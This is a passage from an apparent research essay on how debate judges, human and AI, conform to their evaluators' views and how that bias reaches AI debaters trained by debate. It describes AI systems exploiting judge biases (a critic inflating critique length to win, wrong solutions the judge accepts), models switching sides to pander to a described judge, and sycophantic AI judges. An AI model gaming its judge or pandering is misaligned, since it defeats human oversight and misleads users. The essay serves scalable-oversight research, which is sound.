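| 62% | 38% | 64 | The average effect of asking for a favour |
| 60% | 40% | 94 | |
| 55% | 45% | 390 | |
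| 52.6% | 47.4% | 1,450 | The average effect of stating an expectation |

The last column converts the results of de Quidt and colleagues into votes, assuming that the judges' leanings follow a bell curve centred on "undecided" and that each judge votes for the side they lean towards. On those assumptions, a test with 100 judges per group would probably detect an effect as large as that of asking for a favour, but would have only about an 11% chance of detecting one as small as that of stating an expectation. A team that finds no significant difference with 100 judges per group has therefore learned little about small effects, and should report the range of effects consistent with its data.

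These figures are for judges, not votes. Ten verdicts from one judge provide less evidence than ten verdicts from ten judges, because someone who wants to please the reviewers will probably do so every time. The team should still use more than one debate, since a single transcript may be unusual, and should choose debates that divide people. If 97% of judges vote no whoever reviews them, even a strong wish to please may not show in the votes. Separating conformity from learning requires more judges. The team would need about 190 in each of the four groups to detect a 20-point effect that occurs only among judges whose reviewers will see the verdict.

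The test can also show whether a result depends on the reviewers' views. Suppose 70% of judges vote yes when the reviewers favour yes and 58% when they favour no. The share who would vote yes without any pressure probably lies between the two, so yes would still have a majority. If the figures are 55% and 45%, the winner depends on which answer the reviewers favour.

This reasoning assumes that judges, on average, move towards their reviewers' opinion. When de Quidt and colleagues had about 1,000 people do a task twice, the second time with the strong wording, roughly 65% moved in the requested direction, 30% did not move and 5% moved the opposite way. But their task, giving money to a stranger, carries no duty of impartiality, unlike judging a debate. Judges told outright what their reviewers think may deliberately resist, as Orne suspected, even though a passing remark would have influenced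 them. A team worried about this could give some judges only a truthful profile of the reviewer, such as "has campaigned for the rights of older patients", and let them infer the reviewer's views.

The stated opinion must also outweigh whatever judges have already guessed about the researchers' views. Judges told that the reviewers favour no might still believe that the project's director, who renews their contracts, favours yes. Both groups of judges would then lean towards yes, and the true share could lie below both figures.

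The same design could test whether judges conform more when they depend on their reviewers for work. The team would tell half the judges in each group that their reviewers decide who gets further work, tell the other half that everyone will be invited back, and keep both promises. If the reviewers' opinion changed votes much more among the judges whose reviewers controlled further work, one-off surveys would be a poor guide to how professional judges behave.

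## Guidelines, reference answers and majority verdicts as signals of the wanted answer

A judge on a long project may learn the team's views from how it checks the judge's work, without having to guess them from a letterhead or a stray remark. AI developers already pay many people, called annotators, to compare and label AI output, and the checks on this work can show annotators which answers the developers want. *Users as Annotators* (2025) lists the usual methods: developers measure how often annotators agree, insert questions with predetermined answers, retrain people who do badly, and discard poor data. Debate judges would probably work under similar checks, which are sensible for factual questions but could reveal to the hospital judge how the team wants the debate to end.

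### Imposing a view or asking for one

Annotators usually start with a written guideline containing rules and worked examples. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes prescriptive guidelines from descriptive ones. A prescriptive guideline sets out one view for all annotators to apply, as when a social media company wants moderators to enforce its policy. Under a descriptive guideline, annotators give their own views, as they would in a survey.

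To show the difference, Röttger and colleagues had three groups of 20 people label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group said whether they personally felt a post was hateful, and on average two of them agreed on 73.9% of the posts. The second group used detailed guidelines to decide whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, and agreed on 93.7%. The third group answered the same question as the second with only a short definition, and agreed on 72.5%, no more than the first group. The two lower figures overstate the agreement, because one of the two labels made up roughly four-fifths of the total, and people labelling at random in those proportions would have agreed about two-thirds of the time.

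People given a brief instruction thus still judged by their own opinions, and only the detailed guidelines changed that. A team that tells its judges to "pick the more ethical answer" probably imposes very little of its own view on them. The experiment can't show whether the detailed guidelines changed how anyone felt about the posts, because the researchers asked that group to apply criteria rather than give an opinion.

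The best defence of prescriptive guidelines is that they may legitimately define the task, in which case following them is not conformity. For example, a hospital's ethics board might decide, after public consultation, to give scarce beds to the patients who would gain the most years of life, and then need thousands of verdicts on which detailed policies fit that decision. Röttger and colleagues add that outsiders can read a written standard and object to it, which they can hardly do with the private opinions of 20 annotators.

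Guidelines also remove disagreements that have nothing to do with values. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator and emotionally supportive to another, so they can disagree about an answer even if they want the same things from it. Hospital judges need to know at least whether to choose the side that argued better or the policy they would prefer.

Whether this defence succeeds depends on what the team wants the verdicts for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, by Steve Coyne, describes three roles for annotators. They may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, supply independent evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks, or exercise their own authority as representatives of the public. Annotators who extend the designers' judgment should answer as they think the designers would, so the designers want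 conformity from them. But annotators cannot supply independent evidence, or represent anybody else, if the designers have picked and trained them to agree.

The ethics board wants its judgment extended, but a research team that holds a debate on a value question usually wants evidence. Coyne also warns that when developers advertise independent judgment but still control the answers, the annotators appear responsible for a harmful result, although most of the responsibility remains with the developers.

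### A rule about procedure and an example with a moral

Worked examples are harder to defend than rules, because readers may learn more from them than the writer intended. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied 14 datasets of questions that paid workers wrote to test language models. On average, 73% of the examples in a dataset's instructions shared one simple pattern of words, and about 61% of the collected questions had the same pattern. In one dataset, 36% of the examples asked for somebody's name in much the same phrase, and so did nearly 60% of the collected questions.

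To check whether some tasks simply call for certain phrases, Parmar and colleagues asked ten graduate students to write questions with and without examples in the instructions. For questions about how long events last, 68% used the words "how long" with examples and 38% without. In the task with the name questions, the share of such questions fell from 32% with examples to 8% without. The sample was very small, and the students were writing questions, not judging arguments, but nobody had asked them to copy the wording.

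In the hospital debate, a guideline might include a procedural rule such as "Weigh both sides' evidence before you vote", which leaves the moral question open. It might also include a worked example: "In a debate about kidney transplants, the side favouring younger recipients won, because it showed that they would gain more years of life." A judge can learn from this example that years of life count and that they outweigh an equal claim to care, which is most of what the two sides dispute. A colleague who checks the rules for bias may find nothing wrong, because none of them mentions age.

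Even the procedural rule is not entirely neutral. The yes side has survival figures and the no side mostly has a principle, so a judge told to weigh "evidence" may conclude that the figures matter most. Telling the judge to weigh "evidence and arguments" would be safer. The team could also rewrite the example to teach only procedure, perhaps by describing two debates about transplants. The side favouring younger patients would lose one because it misquoted a study and win the other because its opponent misquoted one.

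A team can unintentionally write its answer to the moral question into its guideline. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) describes a careful version of a common routine. Annotators first try about 50 pilot samples, the researchers answer their questions and revise the guideline, and then five people label each sample independently. The researchers kept the remaining disagreements and treated them as real differences of opinion, which is better than deleting them.

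But if pilot judges disagree about how to allocate hospital beds, a team following this routine may think the guideline lacks a rule and add one, such as "give priority to expected benefit". The next judges will agree more often because the team has decided the debate for them, though the team will believe it has only cleared up an ambiguity.

It is also hard to tell from the labels whether a guideline is clear. The researchers were reassured that all five annotators gave different labels only about 1% of the time, but an instruction with two possible readings would split annotators into two groups and rarely produce five different answers.

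*Thomson* (2026), a report on training language models, recommends checking guidelines for flaws before annotators see them. A language model writes a draft, a person revises it against a list of eight types of flaw, and the model checks it again. The report leaves some flaws, including ethical oversights and unconscious bias, to human judgment. That seems wise, but the reviewer may well share the moral assumptions they are looking for. The procedure is meant to get experts to agree closely, so that developers can use their labels to check AI judges, and an assumption everyone shares would make agreement easier.

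### Checking judges against fixed answers

OpenAI's early work on human feedback openly used the researchers' own preferences as the standard. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the researchers taught labellers the task with written instructions and about 100 of their own comparisons. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), they measured labellers' accuracy by how often labellers and researchers preferred the same summary, which was 73% of the time.

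Ouyang and colleagues went further and screened applicants this way in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Applicants flagged sensitive text and ranked answers, and the researchers compared the results with their own, with a soft cutoff at 75% agreement. Once hired, labellers could ask the researchers about difficult cases in a shared chat room. The screening made sense given the researchers' purpose, since they openly wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences".

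More recent projects still screen for agreement, though the standard may come from experts instead of the researchers. *HPSv3* (2025) describes a model that predicts which of two images people will prefer. Twenty professional artists judged 600 pairs of images, and would-be annotators had to match the artists on at least 16 of 20 pairs drawn from that set. Someone whose own taste matches the artists' on 80% of such pairs would pass about 63% of the time, but someone who matches on 65% would pass only about 12% of the time. The second person could do much better by guessing what an artist would say, so a test meant to select people can also teach them to conform.

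Developers also hide tasks with reference answers among ordinary ones. A judge who knows this, but can't tell which debates are checks, has to treat every debate as a possible check. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) proposes a bonus for annotators who pass such checks. In an experiment with 90 people on Prolific, realistic hidden questions separated good annotators from poor ones better than obvious attention checks such as "Please select the first option".

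Liu and colleagues insist, however, that the hidden questions must have nearly certain answers. If thoughtful people split evenly on a question, a thoughtful annotator is no more likely to match the reference answer than a coin flip. The hospital debate is therefore one of the worst checks a team could choose, since it mainly shows which annotators share the team's opinion. A debate in which one side wants to allocate beds by hair colour would show who is paying attention without revealing the team's view on anything controversial.

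To find suitable questions, Liu and colleagues used a model trained on earlier human preferences and picked the questions on which it was most confident. This method is practical, and they suggest that experts review the selection. On value questions, however, it would test new annotators on whether they agree with the consensus of past annotators.

One experiment shows what can happen when raters know a reviewer's answer. In *The social context of accountability*, 191 women rated how well an interviewer had performed, and half of them first heard that a supervisor had given the interviewer a poor rating. Women who had heard this and who also expected to answer for their ratings gave lower ratings than the others. Their ratings were also less accurate in their overall level, even though some of these women expected a reward based on how their ratings compared with true performance scores.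 Without true scores, the researchers could have seen that the ratings had moved, but not that they had become worse. (Like Ploger, they did not find the more complex thinking that Tetlock's model predicts when people don't know the reviewer's view.)

### Learning the team's taste from corrections

A judge can learn what the team likes from a series of corrections, none of which states a general preference. Le, Edmonds and colleagues (2010), in *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation*, tested something similar with online workers who judged whether products matched a shopper's search. A search for "iphone" matches a phone but not a phone case. Workers had to get through 20 training items, and then got five checks for every 20 ordinary items. When they got a training item or check wrong, they saw the correct answer and the reason for it. The system blocked people who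 made too many mistakes.

Of the 255 people who came to the task, 116 passed the training. The researchers gave all the workers the same instructions but randomly divided them into five groups and varied how often "not matching" was the correct answer in training. It was correct for 8% of the training items in one group and 84% in another. All the groups then judged the same products. The 8% group recognized 70% of the products that did not match, and the 84% group recognized 83%. The published figures imply that these groups labelled about 64% and 75% of all products "not matching". Each group had only 17 to 37 trained workers, so the exact difference is uncertain.

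It was reasonable to learn from the mix of answers in that task. Most of the products did not match, and workers' accuracy rose from 69% to 79% as the mix in the training items came closer to the real one. Value questions have no real mix of correct answers for the training items to match. If the reference answer favours the greater total benefit in eight of ten practice debates about medical ethics, judges will learn that benefit usually wins. This can happen even if all eight explanations are fair and the team has never discussed which principle it prefers.

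*The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) describes a design that openly marks check questions, one for every four ordinary questions, so that workers can learn from them. It also warns that the choice of examples can introduce bias, citing Le and colleagues, who found that majority verdicts were most accurate when the two main answers were about equally common in training. A debate team could apply this finding by choosing practice debates in which each moral principle loses about as often as it wins.

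Informal feedback is harder to balance. Coyne notes that Anthropic's 2022 project kept a Slack channel for discussing hard cases, which would have mixed the researchers' judgments into the raters' own. Judges most want help with hard cases, and the team's opinion can influence them most there. After a few hundred rounds of such help, a judge might vote much as the team would without being able to say what the team believes.

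### When disagreement counts as error

Developers often have no answer of their own and use the annotators' majority instead. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes a public dataset for training language models, in which three to five people compared each pair of answers. The researchers averaged the three scores that were closest together. If five judges scored the hospital debate from −3 ("no" clearly won) to 3 ("yes" clearly won) and gave 2, 2, 1, −2 and −2, the plain average would be 0.2, almost a tie. The HelpSteer3 rule would drop the two negative scores as outliers and record a 2, the rounded average of the other three.

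A rule like this can't influence judges who don't know about it, and they may never find out. They are more likely to notice if they lose work for disagreeing with the majority. Quality assurance for *HelpSteer2* (2024), an earlier dataset, included removing the annotations of people who "consistently had low agreement with others". A judge who hears of such a filter has much the same reason to guess the majority's verdict as one who earns a bonus for matching it.

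The minority in such projects is sizeable. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined 10,000 pairs of answers, each judged by four annotators, and found that the annotators disagreed about which answer was better in about 39% of pairs. The figure excludes pairs for which no annotator had more than a slight preference.

Other projects delete samples that annotators disagree on. *Omni-Reward* (2025) removed 15% of its samples because annotators reached no consensus. Each comparison had explicit criteria, which makes it more plausible that the remaining disagreement was error. In the image project, 9 to 19 people judged each pair, and only pairs with more than 95% confidence among annotators went into training. Deleting the hospital debate would at least avoid giving it a false label, but a model trained on the remaining data would have no examples of how to treat a contested question.

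Agreement can also hide a mistake that most people make. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked paid workers to mark errors in AI-written text, then compared the results with their own careful annotations. The workers agreed with each other reasonably well but underestimated the number of factual errors, especially when the text sounded assertive. AI debaters are likely to sound assertive too, because their reward depends on convincing the judge. Hosking and colleagues discovered the problem because facts can be checked, but on a value question, a panel that had mistaken confidence for a good argument would look reliable because its members agreed.

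### Recording 55 to 45 as one correct answer

Suppose 55% of all suitable judges would honestly vote yes in the hospital debate and 45% would vote no. A random panel of five will then have a yes majority 59% of the time, and in the other 41% of cases the team will record "no" as the correct answer. If the team then checks judges against the recorded answer, an honest judge has about a 51% chance of matching it. A larger panel gives a steadier label, with a yes majority about 84% of the time for 101 judges, but this also makes it more likely that the 45% who honestly vote no will be counted as mistaken.

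A single label also makes this debate look the same as one that people decide by 95 to 5. Ghafouri and colleagues describe training models to predict the majority label as current practice, which discards any sign that people disagreed. The team also loses information about who disagreed. If most of the no votes came from older judges, anyone setting hospital policy would want to know. Röttger and colleagues cite several such patterns, which researchers found by asking annotators for their own views. For example, young adults were more likely than others to rate random social media comments as toxic.

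The label also makes conformity harder to see. If a hint from the team lowers the yes vote from 75% to 60%, the recorded answer is still yes. If the hint lowers it from 52% to 48%, the answer changes to no, as though the judges had completely changed their minds. The team could see from the percentages that the first hint had a much larger effect.

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) shows that an AI judge's verdicts can almost entirely hide a split among readers. Seven readers compared 60 pairs of short stories, and 55.2% of their votes went to stories by models trained to reason at length. The share ranged from 37% to 80% across individual readers, and the researchers' checks suggested that this reflected real differences in taste, not carelessness. An AI judge tuned to match the average ratings of earlier readers preferred the reasoning models'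 story in 98.3% of the pairs. The judge scored each story separately and the researchers counted the higher score as the winner, so a small but consistent difference in scores was enough to produce near unanimity.

Sometimes people need a single answer. A hospital, for example, can't follow two policies for the same bed. Majority rule is a respectable way to settle such a dispute, and Coyne notes that many think it gives even the losing side a reason to accept the result. The team can still accurately record that the panel chose yes by 55 to 45, rather than that yes is correct.

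The percentages can mislead too, because a panel whose members mostly lack settled opinions will also split roughly in half. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend asking the same people again later, and in different words. If the hospital judges mostly choose the same side as before, their disagreement is probably real. If their answers change haphazardly, the 55 to 45 split reflects their values no better than a plain "yes" would.

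## What conforming judges do to the outcome of a debate

Each verdict rewards one of the two AI systems, so if the judges repeatedly lean towards the research team's view, the systems will learn from that bias.

### How the bias reaches the debaters

Suppose that judges who know nothing about the team would split evenly on hospital beds, but the team favours yes and judges simply follow the team in 40% of debates. Verdicts in the other 60% split evenly, so yes wins 70% of the time. A system that can choose its own answer will earn more than twice as much reward by opening with yes as by opening with no. Training strengthens whatever earns reward, so after enough debates the system will probably open with yes almost every time, even though nobody has told it what the team thinks. People who ask the trained system about hospital beds will then get the team's opinion, and may reasonably assume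 that it won on the arguments.

If both systems are free to choose their sides, both may open with yes, and then the judge never hears the case for no. Many debate experiments avoid this by assigning the sides.

When the systems are assigned sides, what they learn depends on how the judges conform. A judge who votes with the team as a shortcut ignores the arguments, so neither side can change that verdict by arguing differently. Good arguments therefore persuade fewer judges. A rebuttal that would win over 10 of every 100 independent judges wins over only 6. But a judge who reads the transcript with the team's outlook in mind, as the students in the 1989 experiment seem to have done, will still respond to arguments the team would like. The system defending "no" might then drop the claim that every patient counts equally and argue that age limits cost more years of life than they save. It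 could win more often, but the judge would no longer hear the main moral objection to the policy.

AI systems can discover a judge's weaknesses from the reward alone. When Kenton and colleagues trained a model by debate on mathematics problems, they at first set no word limit for the critic. Its critiques grew much longer, and it soon won on almost every problem because the judge was biased towards long answers. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this. The researchers think exploiting the judge is "probably the default result" of debate training unless developers restrict the players.

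With the limits in place, training with a critic kept the judge able to tell right solutions from wrong ones for much longer, as debate's inventors had hoped. Without a critic, the system quickly learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% for a system rewarded directly for correct answers.

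This success may not carry over to conformity. A critic helps by pointing out a mistake the judge has missed, but a judge who conforms to the team's view may have missed nothing. The no side could warn the judge not to follow the team, though that would also remind the judge what the team thinks. Kenton and colleagues only knew that reward and accuracy had diverged because they had the correct answers. Without those answers in the hospital debate, a rising reward for yes would look like progress.

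Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, propose measuring a debate design's quality by the accuracy of its most persuasive answer. By that measure, if judges conform so strongly that the team's answer always wins, the debate is exactly as accurate as the team.

### Debaters who know their judge

Debaters may pander to a judge even without training. For *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, researchers asked four language models for their positions on moral dilemmas and other contested questions. They kept the 145 questions on which every model gave the same answer when the wording changed. They then described to each model a judge likely to disagree with it, said it would have to persuade that judge, and let it choose a side. For example, a model that put duty above revenge faced a vindictive judge inclined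 towards vigilante justice.

All four models often switched from their own position to the one that suited the judge. They rarely switched when the researchers gave no description of the judge, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The models also switched in "consultancy", a setup often compared with debate, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often in consultancy than in debate, while the two OpenAI models switched more often in debate.

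The experiment shows what the debaters expected to work, but not whether it did, because the judge was another language model that was told to be objective and never saw the description. Switching may even hurt a debater's chances, since the models were more persuasive when they argued for their own position. Oddly, a separate AI model that compared individual arguments rated those against a model's own position as clearer and more relevant. In training, a system would learn from its rewards whether pleasing the judge was worth arguing less well.

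The judge also chose the same answer in about 85% of the debates on a given question, whichever models were arguing. The researchers suspect that the judge's prior beliefs were largely responsible, though some positions may be easier to defend. If they are right, a debater could gain a lot by knowing which way the judge leans, even without knowing that the leaning came from a research team.

### When more judges make the result worse

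A natural response to biased judges is to use more of them. The following illustration, with invented numbers, shows when this backfires. Assume that the hospital question has a better answer and that a judge working independently finds it 70% of the time. As before, 40% of verdicts simply follow the evaluators and the other 60% are independent. The accuracy of a single verdict then depends on whether the evaluators are right:

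evaluators right: 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.82

evaluators wrong: 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.42

The table shows how often the majority of a panel finds the better answer.

| Judges on the panel | Nobody follows the evaluators | 40% follow, evaluators right | 40% follow, evaluators wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 82% | 42% |
| 5 | 84% | 96% | 35% |
| 25 | 98% | Over 99.9% | 21% |
| 101 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 5% |

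As a panel grows, its majority becomes more likely to give the answer a single judge would usually give. When the evaluators are wrong, that answer is wrong too, so a panel of 101 judges is wrong far more often than a single judge.

The damage is hard to see in individual judges. If the evaluators are right on 80% of questions, a single judge who conforms in this way is right 74% of the time, compared with 70% for an independent judge. But a panel of 101 conforming judges is right only about 81% of the time, barely more often than the evaluators themselves, while a panel of 101 independent judges would almost never be wrong.

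The team also cannot detect the problem by checking how often judges agree with it. When the evaluators are right, conformity raises agreement from 70% to 82%. When they are wrong, it raises agreement from 30% to 58%. The team could take either increase as a good sign, and the increase is larger when the evaluators are wrong. The level of agreement doesn't reveal the problem either. A team that sees 58% agreement might have independent judges, 58% of whom favour its answer, or it might just as well have conforming judges, 70% of whom would have rejected its answer if they had decided for themselves.

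Even when neither answer to the hospital question is better, the same arithmetic applies to how judges would have voted independently. If 70% of them would have voted no, a panel of 101 judges evaluated by a team that favours yes will still report yes about 95% of the time.

Suppose a proportion c of verdicts follow the evaluators, and independent judges are right with probability p. When the evaluators are wrong, a single verdict is right with probability (1 − c) × p. Larger panels do harm once this probability falls below one half. If independent judges are right 70% of the time, that happens when c exceeds about 29%. On a closer question, where they are right only 55% of the time, it happens when c exceeds about 9%.

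No one has directly estimated c for debate judges. The randomized test described earlier would do so, because the gap in yes votes between its two groups is the share of verdicts that follow the reviewers. De Quidt and colleagues found effects that correspond to gaps of about 24 points for asking a favour and 5 for stating an expectation. By that standard, a c of 40% is pessimistic. If c were 24%, a panel of 101 judges would still be right about 74% of the time when its reviewers were wrong, so adding judges would improve accuracy, though slowly.

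However, an average could hide worse results on hard questions. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people appeared to supervise an AI system successfully. They suggest that people probably answered the questions themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the system. Debate judges might likewise decide for themselves when they know the answer and otherwise follow their evaluators. If they followed the evaluators in 5% of easy debates and 43% of hard ones, with equal numbers of each, the average would be 24%. Larger panels would then do harm in the hard debates, where the team most needed help.

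### Allowing for a limited share of errors

Researchers at AISI have tried to design debates that still work when people make some systematic errors. Their interest comes from safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out four claims a developer would have to defend. The first is that training has come close to an equilibrium, where neither debater can do much better by changing its strategy. The second is that a system trained to that point makes mistakes in only a small share of cases. The third is that this share will not grow while the system is in use, and the fourth is that so few mistakes cannot cause an unacceptable outcome. The argument also assumes that human judgments reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions people judge. Buhl and colleagues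 conclude that the argument "is not strong with current techniques".

Conformity threatens the assumption about human judgments most directly. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, looks for a weaker version of this assumption. Asking more people removes only random errors, so Irving allows for some systematic ones, assuming only that people are wrong on at most a small share of questions, ε (epsilon), and that nobody knows which ones.

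In the proposed protocol, one debater, Alice, defends a statement and the other, Bob, attacks it. Parts of the argument depend on people's answers to simpler questions. Bob may choose any set of these questions, up to a fraction ε of all questions, and change the answers however he likes. Alice can win only if she has an argument that survives any such change. If people answer less than ε of the questions wrongly, Bob could have chosen exactly those questions, so an argument that survives every choice cannot depend on the wrong answers. This holds for debaters of unlimited ability, but Irving is less sure what happens with realistic ones.

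Conformity strains the assumption because the errors it causes cluster on particular kinds of question. Suppose judges answer 1,000 questions for the same team, and 30 of them are about weighing total benefit against equal treatment. The team's view leads the judges to the wrong answer on all 30. Those are 3% of the questions, which is below an ε of 5%, so Bob can rewrite all 30 answers and defeat any argument for yes that depends on them. If Alice defends no instead, he can defeat her in the same way. The protocol therefore gives no answer on hospital beds, which is the only reason it avoids the wrong one.

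Wei Dai raised a similar objection in a comment on Irving's post, using the problem of whether a computer program will ever stop. Only a tiny fraction of all possible answers matter for one program, so Bob could rewrite every answer that matters.

The team could instead count errors only among the questions that come up in the hospital debate. If there are 10 of these and 6 are about benefit and equality, people are wrong on 60% of them, and the assumption fails. Irving points out that the questions people normally answer may differ greatly from the ones trained debaters ask, and that debaters might concentrate on the ones people get wrong. Conforming judges would encourage this, because the system arguing for yes wins disputes about benefit and equality and would learn to turn every dispute into one of those.

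Dai also asked how anyone could check the value of ε without true answers to compare it with. Irving replied that developers can sometimes get more accurate answers by spending more, for example on teams of experts with plenty of time. Otherwise they might raise ε until the system stopped making progress and then lower it a little, which Irving said "isn't amazing". A panel of experts would not reveal conformity if it was accountable to the same research team as the judges. Comparing two ordinary panels accountable to teams with opposite opinions might reveal more, since conformity would pull their judgments in different directions.

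### What recent debate experiments tested

Several recent experiments have tested human judges who were biased or easy to mislead. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The judges assessed claims, for example that homemade cloth masks block germs less well than surgical masks. They gave a first answer, questioned either two opposing AI debaters or one AI adviser over three rounds, then answered again and wrote a justification. The single adviser argued for the wrong answer about half the time.

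Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with a single adviser fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. Debate improved accuracy by about 7 points for both sceptics and mainstream judges. The single adviser lowered accuracy most when it argued against judges who had started with the right answer, and about half of those judges then abandoned it. In the published version, which also covers claims about climate change, Rahman and colleagues report that debate had an advantage of 4 to 10 points over a single adviser.

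The experiment is encouraging because these judges had strong opinions and still moved towards the evidence. But they hadn't adopted their biases to match the researchers' views, and they had no particular reason to think the researchers would prefer a biased answer.

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues reported a larger test with 507 human judges. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as mirror life. About half the judges began with a correct general belief about the topic and half with a false one. In the main debate condition, each judge chose a statement, read one debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, there was no real change in accuracy (51.3% before and 48.8% after). The debate judges had started below the 50%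 expected from guessing, so some of their gain may have come from changing answers at random.

AISI suggests that researchers test pooling several people's judgments and giving more weight to confident ones. Carro and colleagues tried both in the same experiment. When they combined the verdicts of small groups by majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When they weighted votes by confidence, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy further. These judges had no evaluator's opinion to follow, so the results are weak evidence about a panel that has one. Confidence might be a worse guide in such a panel if knowing that the team agrees makes a judge surer.

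The third experiment, also from October 2026, comes closest to showing what debaters could gain by exploiting judges. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had AI systems debate who was guilty in four detective stories. They rewrote one side's arguments to be longer, to use professional jargon, to contain logical fallacies or to exploit people's attachment to what they hear first. The rewritten side accused the real culprit in some versions and an innocent suspect in others. Each of 369 people read one debate and chose who they thought was guilty. They were paid $4.50, plus 50 cents if they were right.

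The rewriting moved verdicts towards the altered side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for the four techniques ranged from about 7 to 11 points, but none was statistically significant on its own. The researchers kept only debates in which the rewriting swayed at least one of six AI judges, so a typical long or jargon-filled argument might have less effect. If judges would otherwise split evenly, their verdicts would shift by the same amount towards a team's opinion if about 17% of them simply followed it.

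All three experiments scored judges against known answers: fact-checked labels for the COVID-19 claims, the researchers' own true and false statements (which no outside experts had checked), and the solutions to the detective stories. Elasky and colleagues did too, and found that debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Nobody can check whether a debater has that advantage on a value question. Only the 2025 experiment on subjective questions, which used an AI judge, had no answer key.

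None of these experiments varied what judges knew about their evaluators' views, and no other debate experiment appears to have done so. Rahman et al. and Carro et al. varied or balanced the judges' own beliefs, while Liu, Rashkovan et al. varied how the debaters argued.

Using an answer key can also hide conformity. If the researchers believe the correct answer, a judge who guesses their opinion and follows it will count as more accurate. A COVID-19 sceptic, for instance, may have assumed that university researchers accept mainstream science and moved towards it partly for that reason. This could account for some of the improvement between the judges' first and second answers. It would not explain why debate did better than a single adviser, because the same researchers evaluated the judges in both cases.

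## AI judges that follow stated views and other judges

In debate training, the judge is usually another language model, because people are too slow and expensive to read every debate. AI judges can also be more accurate. In the COVID-19 experiment, Rahman and colleagues gave language models personas that matched their human judges. After a debate, the models were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the people. But one model may judge every debate in a training run, so if it conforms to its evaluators' views, there are no judges with different views to outvote it.

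An AI judge may favour an evaluator's view because it learned from human verdicts that were conformist, or because its prompt (the text it receives along with the debate) reveals what a user, a developer or a panel thinks.

### What a model inherits from human verdicts

Suppose a model learns to judge debates from people who would have split evenly on a question about hospital beds, but who voted yes 70% of the time because their team favoured it. The model is trained on the transcripts and verdicts, without the briefing that stated the team's view, so it learns that the case for yes usually wins. If it always picks the likelier winner, it may choose yes in nearly every such debate. Leaving the team's opinion out of its prompt will not prevent this.

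If the training data came from several teams, and the model could tell from the task instructions which team had written them, it could instead learn to follow its evaluators, because siding with the team that wrote the instructions would predict the human verdicts well. It might then follow a new team whose views no human judge had ever heard.

No published experiment seems to have traced conformity from human debate judges into a model. The nearest evidence concerns sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with a view that someone has stated. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, cites earlier work by Sharma and colleagues that attributes sycophancy to human preference data, in which raters reward models for giving way. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o more sycophantic, contrary to the company's guidelines. OpenAI said the cause was how it had weighted feedback signals,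 according to *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). In these cases, raters who like agreement teach a model to please them, whereas in the hospital debate a conforming judge teaches it to please the judge's employer.

Removing opinionated examples from the training data may not stop a model from learning to agree with users. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a model can pick up this tendency from neutral data when it trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The researchers also audited a training dataset by having an AI judge, which wasn't told which answers were preferred, score how far each answer agreed with the user. A team running AI debates could similarly check how often the side closer to its own opinion won. A high rate would be a warning that the judge may be conforming to the team's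 views, though that side may simply have argued better.

### Changed answers and changed ratings

It is easier to test how a model responds to opinions in its prompt. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (Guerra, Qu and Hu, 2026) separated two easily confused effects. Other people's opinions can change the answer a model gives, and they can change how a judge rates the same answer.

Four small open models answered 1,500 factual questions, then answered them again after reading responses attributed to six named people. The researchers wrote these responses so that all six were correct, all six gave the same wrong answer, or the group was evenly divided.

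The effect on the models' answers was large. On questions that invite common misconceptions, a classifier estimated support for the wrong answer at 14.2% on average when models simply answered again and 32.6% when all six people were wrong. It only fell to 9.0% when all six were correct. Giving one of the six a title such as "team leader" made the revised answers slightly worse, by about 0.04 points on a five-point scale. The judges who rated the answers could not see the six responses, so the title influenced the models answering the questions, not the judges.

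To measure the effect on judging, Guerra and colleagues had six models rate the same revised answers with and without the six responses in view. On the misconception questions, seeing the responses raised a Mistral model's ratings when the six people were right and lowered them when they were wrong. It had the opposite effect on four other models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini, and almost no effect on a Qwen model. Seeing other opinions can therefore change a judge's rating of the same answer, and averaging over several judges could hide this. The analysis did not record whether the answer under review agreed with the group, so the results do not show that Mistral's model followed the group or that the four others resisted it.

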